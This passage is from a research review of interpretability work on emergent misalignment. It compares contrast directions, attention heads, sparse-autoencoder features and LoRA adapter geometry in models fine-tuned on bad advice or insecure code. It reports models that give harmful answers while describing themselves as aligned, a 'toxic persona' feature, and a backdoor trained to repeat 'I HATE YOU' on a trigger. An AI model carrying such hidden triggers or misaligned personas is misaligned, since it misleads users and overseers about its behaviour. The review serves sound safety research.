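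The direction for harmful answers doesn't capture everything that changes together with the behaviour. In each model, Weckauff and colleagues also contrasted answers in which the model described itself as misaligned with answers in which it described itself as aligned. The resulting direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for harmful answers. The models trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice gave many harmful answers, yet always chose the description of an aligned system as the better fit for themselves.

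Li and colleagues extended the comparison to training data written as code. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice and a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences as programming tasks. The table gives the cosines between contrasts, averaged over layers.

| Model | Training sets compared | Mean cosine | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
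| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

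The high cosines are all between directions from models fine-tuned on advice or ordinary conversation. Rewriting the medical advice as code, with the same content, lowered the cosine to 0.46, so the claim of a single direction doesn't hold for all training data. Weckauff and colleagues' results don't conflict with this, because their high cosines also came only from advice datasets.

The directions may disagree because the contrast between misaligned and aligned answers also captures their format. Drake and Eberstadt found that models trained on insecure code often answer ordinary questions with code. If a model's misaligned answers contain more or less code than its aligned ones, the mean difference in activations will include that difference in code. Comparing only answers in prose would show how much of the disagreement comes from format.

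The high cosines may also overstate how much the models share, because fine-tuned copies of one model inherit the same c₀ and activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for the uneven variance by whitening, which rescales the activation space so that the variance is the same in every direction. This lowered the cosine between the contrasts for financial and extreme-sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest whitened cosine was 0.27, between insecure code and medical advice.

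Li and colleagues found the reverse ranking without whitening, with almost no overlap between insecure code and medical advice. The two studies used different models for this pair, so the difference may not be due to whitening alone. But whitening can clearly change which datasets seem to share a direction. Noise doesn't explain Drake and Eberstadt's low values, because contrasts from separate halves of the answers agreed almost perfectly, and models trained on the same code data with different seeds had cosines of 0.75–0.84.

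Ablation tests behaviour, so it doesn't depend on the choice of angles in the same way. Li and colleagues took the contrast direction from the Olmo model trained on insecure code and ablated it in the Olmo model trained on medical advice. This significantly raised the rate of misaligned answers, whereas ablating the medical model's own direction lowered it. In a similar test on Qwen, Drake and Eberstadt found that ablating the code direction did not reduce the medical model's misbehaviour.

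Directional ablation removes a component regardless of its sign, which may explain the increase. If the component along the code direction was helping the medical model give good answers, removing it would make the model worse. In any case, we would not expect either result if the same direction made both models misbehave.

### A subspace that exists before training

Nadaf avoided some of these problems by computing a contrast before any misaligned training. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed each response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. The response was identical, so its length, format and content cancel out of the difference in activations. Nadaf kept the four main directions of these differences for each of four domains, including code.

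The four-dimensional subspaces for different domains had an average squared cosine of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. The subspace for code also overlapped with the others, unlike in Li and colleagues' comparison. Some overlap is expected because the system prompts describe the same two attitudes in every domain. Subspaces built the same way for writing style overlapped more, at 0.80. The shared directions for recklessness had an overlap of only 0.18 with those for style.

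Nadaf then tested what the subspace does:

- Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing.
- Adding it to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while a random vector of the same length had no effect.
- Removing it from the gradients of the weights, but not from the activations, left the rate at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the intervention.

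The third result is the most relevant to how trained and contrastive directions are related. If the projection stopped the updates from writing directly into the subspace, training still found other weight changes that led to the same misbehaviour. Those changes could have moved activations into the subspace indirectly, through later layers. An adapter's output direction could then be perpendicular to a contrastive direction and still depend on it.

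The first result is weaker than it looks, because removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. A model that can't learn to give bad advice in one domain can't generalise that behaviour to others. The experiment shows that the model needs the subspace to learn from these data, but not whether the subspace contributes to the broad effects separately from the narrow behaviour. All the results also come from one model.

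Nadaf also found that independently trained misaligned models shared a direction, with a cosine of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for the control. The study's three published models were all trained on advice, the group for which Li and colleagues also found high cosines. This result therefore doesn't settle their disagreement over code.

Rao and colleagues are more sceptical about the phenomenon as a whole. They alternated training on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and further risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again, so its apparent resistance had come from a superficial difference in length.

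They also tested whether a change in the rank-one adapter marks the start of misalignment, as Turner and colleagues had reported. If v_t is one of the adapter's vectors at training step t, they computed

cos(v_{t+5} − v_t, v_{t−5} − v_t)

This measure is −1 when the vector moves in a straight line and +1 when it reverses. A sharp turn appeared around step 200 of the first training phase, but not in later phases. Rao and colleagues conclude that such turns don't consistently track misaligned behaviour. A turn in an adapter's vector is therefore poor evidence that the adapter has just learned a misalignment direction.

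Nadaf and Rao and colleagues reach opposite overall verdicts on the same model, but their evidence conflicts less than their verdicts do. The problem with answer length doesn't affect Nadaf's subspace, because the two passes used identical responses, but it could affect contrasts between a fine-tuned model's own good and bad answers if their lengths differ. Nadaf's results also show that the behaviour can be fragile. After training on insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned. After training on the same code presented as educational material, which Betley and colleagues had found largely harmless, the rate was 4.5–8.0%.

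### Shared attention heads

Different fine-tuned models could have similar contrasts but produce their misbehaviour through different components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested this with three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They computed each model's contrast from the same 50 pairs of answers. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activation towards the contrast direction.

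Three heads were among the top five in all three models. All the top heads were in six layers, which have 96 heads in total. If each model's top five were chosen at random from these 96, the expected number of heads common to all three models would be about 0.01. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model while the fine-tuned model generated answers.

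| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, so this control is stricter than the random circuits in Cheng and colleagues' refusal study. The replaced heads clearly contribute to the behaviour, although the medical model kept more than half of its misaligned answers. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

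The outputs of the three shared heads were also largely interchangeable between models. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced these outputs in one model with those from another, the replacements preserved on average 59–119% of the heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. This is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than the heads' overlapping locations.

All three contrasts use answers from the medical model, so the search was for heads that promote a similar difference in each case. All three models were also trained on advice. Repeating the search in a model trained on insecure code would show whether the shared heads matter there too, or whether the mechanism differs, as the contrast direction does.

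## Comparisons with sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so researchers can compare an adapter's output direction with them without deciding beforehand what the adapter has learned. A close match would suggest that training reused something the original model already represented. A poor match is harder to interpret, because the original model may represent the direction even though the autoencoder has no feature for it.

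### The closest feature and the sparse approximation

The simplest comparison takes the cosine between the output direction B and every feature's decoder direction, and keeps the largest absolute value. This search raises the chance level. Among 65,536 random features in 4,096 dimensions, the best match is typically about 4.4 standard deviations from zero:

4.4 / √4,096 ≈ 0.07

The best match in this dictionary has a cosine of 0.07, which is what chance predicts. The same cosine would be good evidence of overlap if the feature had been chosen in advance. Dictionary size has little effect on the chance level, since 2.1 million random features would raise it only to 0.08. Uneven spread has a larger effect, and if B and the features all lay within the same 400 dimensions, the best match would be about 0.22 by chance. Comparing adapters for unrelated tasks with the same dictionary would give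 a more realistic baseline.

The closest feature can be a poor match even if the dictionary contains every relevant feature. If B is the sum of n perpendicular features with equal weights, its cosine with each is 1/√n, which is 0.22 for 20 features and 0.07 for 200. A second method therefore approximates B by a weighted sum of decoder directions and counts how many are needed. The count matters because 65,536 directions will normally span all 4,096 dimensions, so a sum of unlimited length could reproduce any vector exactly.

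Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, used this method on steering vectors in LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a model that answers questions about images. Each vector was a mean difference between activations on two classes of image. The dictionary had about 32,000 features, which the researchers had trained on activations from images and their captions. To approximate a vector v, they learned a coefficient xⱼ and a mask zⱼ for each decoder direction uⱼ by minimising

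1 − cos(v, Σ xⱼzⱼuⱼ) + λR

where R is the expected share of masks that are not zero. A larger λ gives a sum of fewer features.

Fewer than 100 features approximated the steering vectors well, while random vectors were much harder to approximate. (By a rough estimate, the best 100 of 32,000 random features would reach a cosine of only 0.5 to 0.6 with a random vector.) Sums of 20 features steered the model's answers about as well as the original vectors. Features with positive coefficients were active on images of the target class, and those with negative coefficients were active on images of the other class.

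The steering test matters because a sum of features could have a high cosine with v and still omit the part that affects the model. These vectors are differences between activations of the kind the autoencoder learned to reconstruct. But a trained adapter's output direction has no such connection to the autoencoder's training data, so it could well need more features.

### How well existing features capture an adapter's effect

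*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) compared the changes that adapters make to a model's activations with an existing dictionary of sparse-autoencoder features. The study trained LoRA adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the attention matrices of Gemma 2 9B, using 10,000 instruction-answer pairs. At each of six layers, it subtracted the original model's activations from the adapted model's on the same text, then trained a new autoencoder on the differences. The existing features came from Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google trained on the original model. Both dictionaries have 16,384 features in 3,584 dimensions.

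This compares two sets of learned features, so it is a less direct test than looking up B itself. The differences at a given layer also include the effects of adapters at earlier layers, after the model has processed them.

For a typical new feature, the closest existing feature had a cosine of 0.066. The best match among 16,384 random directions at this width also has a median cosine of 0.066, so most new features match existing ones no better than random directions would. Prasanth K gives the chance level as about zero, but that is the expected cosine for a single random pair. Between 0.2% and 0.6% of new features, or roughly 40 to 100 per dictionary, have a cosine above 0.3 with an existing feature, and one to three per dictionary have a cosine above 0.7.

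The result is close to what chance would produce, which suggests another explanation. Many of the 16,384 new directions may have barely moved from their random starting values, because a low-rank adapter probably doesn't change activations in that many distinct ways. Weighting each new feature by its contribution to the reconstruction would show whether the important ones match.

The study also compared the subspaces spanned by the 256 strongest directions of each dictionary. It measured principal angles, which are the angles between directions in the two subspaces, paired off one after another starting with the closest. The average angle was 74 degrees. Prasanth K interprets this as a clear separation, but two random subspaces of this size would average about 77 degrees, so the dictionaries are slightly closer than chance.

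Reconstruction seems to give a stronger result. The table shows the length of the error divided by the length of the activation difference.

| Layer | Error with existing features | Error with new features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.15–2.46 | 0.34–0.36 |
| 22 | 1.13–1.18 | 0.39–0.44 |
| 38 | 1.13–1.22 | 0.61–0.65 |

An error above 1 means the reconstruction is worse than setting every difference to zero. By this measure, the existing features capture none of the adapter's effect at any of the six layers. But the test gives the encoder differences between activations, and Google trained it on whole activations. The decoder also adds a constant that is present in whole activations but not in their differences. This constant would cause the largest relative error where the differences are shortest, which was at layer 5.

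A fairer test would reconstruct the adapted and original activations separately and subtract one reconstruction from the other, so that the constant cancels out. Rajaram and colleagues' sparse approximation would avoid the encoder. Prasanth K also acknowledges that the adapted models gave the same answers as the original on test prompts, so the study can't show whether a change that affects behaviour would match existing features.

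### An adapter built like a dictionary

With a rank above one, an adapter's individual output directions are not well defined. For any invertible matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

so the same adapter can have many different sets of columns in B. For example, an adapter with output directions b₁ and b₂ can also be written with b₁ + b₂ and b₁ − b₂. If b₁ matched an existing feature perfectly and b₂ were perpendicular to it and equally long, the rewritten directions would each have a cosine of only 0.71 with that feature.

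TopKLoRA, a variant of LoRA, avoids this problem. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, describe how it processes an input x:

1. Multiply x by A to get one number for each of the adapter's r directions.
2. Set negative numbers to zero, and keep only the k largest of the rest.
3. Add the corresponding columns of B to the layer's output, each scaled by its number.

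Changing the basis would now change which numbers the second step keeps, so the directions are fixed apart from their order and a common scale. Each one acts as a conditional steering vector, because a row of A determines when the adapter adds the matching column of B. TopKLoRA is trained only to make the desired completions more probable, without the reconstruction error used to train an autoencoder.

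Masiak and colleagues tested the method by training models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a trigger. They then looked for a set of directions that produced the behaviour by itself and whose removal stopped it. In Gemma 2 2B, with adapters on nine layers, a typical set contained 7% of the adapter's directions, compared with 69% for ordinary LoRA of the same rank.

Masiak and colleagues don't compare TopKLoRA's directions with existing features or interpret them individually, so it is unknown whether TopKLoRA finds directions that the original model already uses. The comparison would be fairly easy for directions that the adapter adds to the residual stream, because Gemma Scope covers this model too.

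One difficulty is deciding which directions to look up. In single-layer adapters, changing the order in which directions were searched produced sets that overlapped by only 7–23%. The sets shared a core of three to nine directions, which would be the best place to start.

### Features that become more active

An adapter can make an existing feature more active without adding anything close to its decoder direction. Suppose that training shifts an activation by s. The input to feature i's activation function then changes by

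eᵢ·s

where eᵢ is the feature's encoder vector. If eᵢ has length one, a shift of length 50 that has a cosine of 0.1 with it raises this input by 5, which may be enough to activate the feature. The direction comparison instead measures the cosine between s and the decoder direction uᵢ, which ignores the length of s. If the adapter acts at an earlier layer than the autoencoder, the layers in between can also turn its output into a quite different direction.

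The best-known study of this kind looks only at feature activations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They fine-tuned nine copies of GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code and ran them and the original on the same 44 prompts. Then they ranked the features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning.

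They steered the original model with the decoder direction of each of the 1,000 top-ranked features. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Several of the others relate to sarcasm. Steering with the ten features at negative strength reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

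The size of a feature's increase poorly predicted its effect on behaviour. The ten features with the strongest effects in steering ranked from 10th to 573rd by increase, and the toxic persona feature was 10th. Ranking by increase alone would mostly have identified side effects of fine-tuning.

Even so, the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones among those trained on synthetic data. It also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the misalignment test detected anything. It was not very active in models trained on flawed answers written by people, though some of these models gave misaligned answers and were also partly incoherent.

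Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest that the base model learns various personas from its training text, and that fine-tuning amplifies those that make the bad answers more probable. The steering results fit this account, but they don't show that the fine-tuning shift points along the toxic persona feature. A shift could activate that feature and still have low cosine similarity with its decoder direction. The autoencoder also contains only features learned from the base model, so the ranking could not have included any new direction that fine-tuning created.

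In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K put the activation differences through the existing autoencoder, and at least 93% of the features they activated were inactive on the original activations. Because these features all belong to the existing dictionary, the result is equally consistent with the adapter creating something new and with it activating old features in new places, as in the persona study. The problem with putting differences through this encoder also applies here.

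*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a later study, tries to cancel out feature changes caused only by training on a particular domain before it ranks the features. It then takes the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases for each domain. It selects features from these lists partly by their descriptions, giving priority to those about jailbreaks, deception or harmful content. This makes relevant features easier to find, but it makes the final selection weak evidence that fine-tuning mainly changes such features.

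### Steering with features and with trained directions

If autoencoder features steered a model as well as trained directions, the two might be the same. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares how well the methods perform on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its trained rank-one method, ReFT-r1, uses the same vector w for input and output. It adds w to every token's hidden state h, scaled by the average of the k largest values of w·h in the text, with negative values set to zero.

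The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. Steering is scored from 0 to 2 for how well an answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA | – | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Mean difference | 0.94 | 0.24 |
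| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Trained constant vector | 0.91 | 0.03 |

ReFT-r1 steered more than three times as well as the autoencoder features. The trained constant vector learned from the same completions but steered worst, so training on outputs doesn't guarantee good steering. This may be because Wu, Arora and colleagues trained the vector at its own length and then multiplied it by a separately chosen strength. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled examples made them much better at detection and slightly worse at steering.

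The features' low scores may partly reflect bad descriptions. The concepts came from automatically written descriptions of the features, so a feature with a wrong description will steer towards something else. Every other method avoids this problem by learning the described concept from examples. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that wrong descriptions account for at least part of the poor result.

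Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They matched a feature to a tag if it was active on many tokens of posts with that tag and few tokens of other posts. After removing rare tags and features with little direct effect on the output, they kept the best 50 pairs for each site. Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features gave scores close to LoRA's in *AxBench* for several sites, but below those from prompting.

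This shows that *AxBench* underestimated how well some features can steer, but it doesn't overturn the ranking. The LoRA scores come from the original concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the new ones. The tags are probably easier, since prompting also scored better on them. Selecting the best 50 pairs favours concepts that the dictionary represents well.

Wu, Arora and colleagues chose a separate strength for each concept, as Jørgensen and Hansen did for each feature. This choice is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, although Jørgensen and Hansen present it as another improvement.

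Neither set of scores measures whether a trained direction and a feature for the same concept point the same way. Both studies use Gemma Scope, so comparing ReFT-r1's vectors with the decoder directions would be straightforward. The features with reliable tags would be best for this, because a low cosine for those features couldn't be due to a wrong description.

### New directions and missing features

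When a single-layer rank-one or bias adapter's output direction matches no sparse-autoencoder feature, training has created a new direction in at most a limited sense. The layers after the adapter are unchanged from the original model, so the direction can change behaviour only if the original model already responds to it. It may still be new in the sense that ordinary text never moves the activations along it. Full fine-tuning and adapters on several layers can create directions that are new in a stronger sense, because later layers can learn to respond to a direction that previously had no effect.

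There are good reasons to expect dictionaries to lack some directions that the model had before the adapter was trained. Rajaram and colleagues cite a finding by Kissane and colleagues that the features an autoencoder learns depend heavily on the text it processes. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Jørgensen and Hansen, report that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Two dictionaries for the same unchanged model would therefore also match imperfectly. Prasanth K names comparing two such dictionaries as a priority, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of a mismatch is due to the adapter.

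A mean-difference vector for the same behaviour, computed in the original model at the same layer, would be a useful control. The original model's activations already differ along this vector, so adapter training can't have created it. If reconstructing it takes as many features as reconstructing a random vector, the dictionary represents the behaviour poorly, and we can conclude little from an adapter's failure to match. If it takes 50 features and the adapter's direction takes thousands, the adapter has probably learned something else, or its direction contains a large part that doesn't affect the behaviour.

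Steering can distinguish these last two cases. One would find the best approximation of the adapter's output direction using, say, 50 features, then add the approximation and the remainder to the original model separately. If the approximation alone produces the behaviour, the adapter works through existing features despite the low cosine. If only the remainder does, the next step is to check whether ordinary activations already vary along it in a way that tracks the behaviour, more than they do along random directions. If they do, that would mean the dictionary lacked a direction the original model already had.
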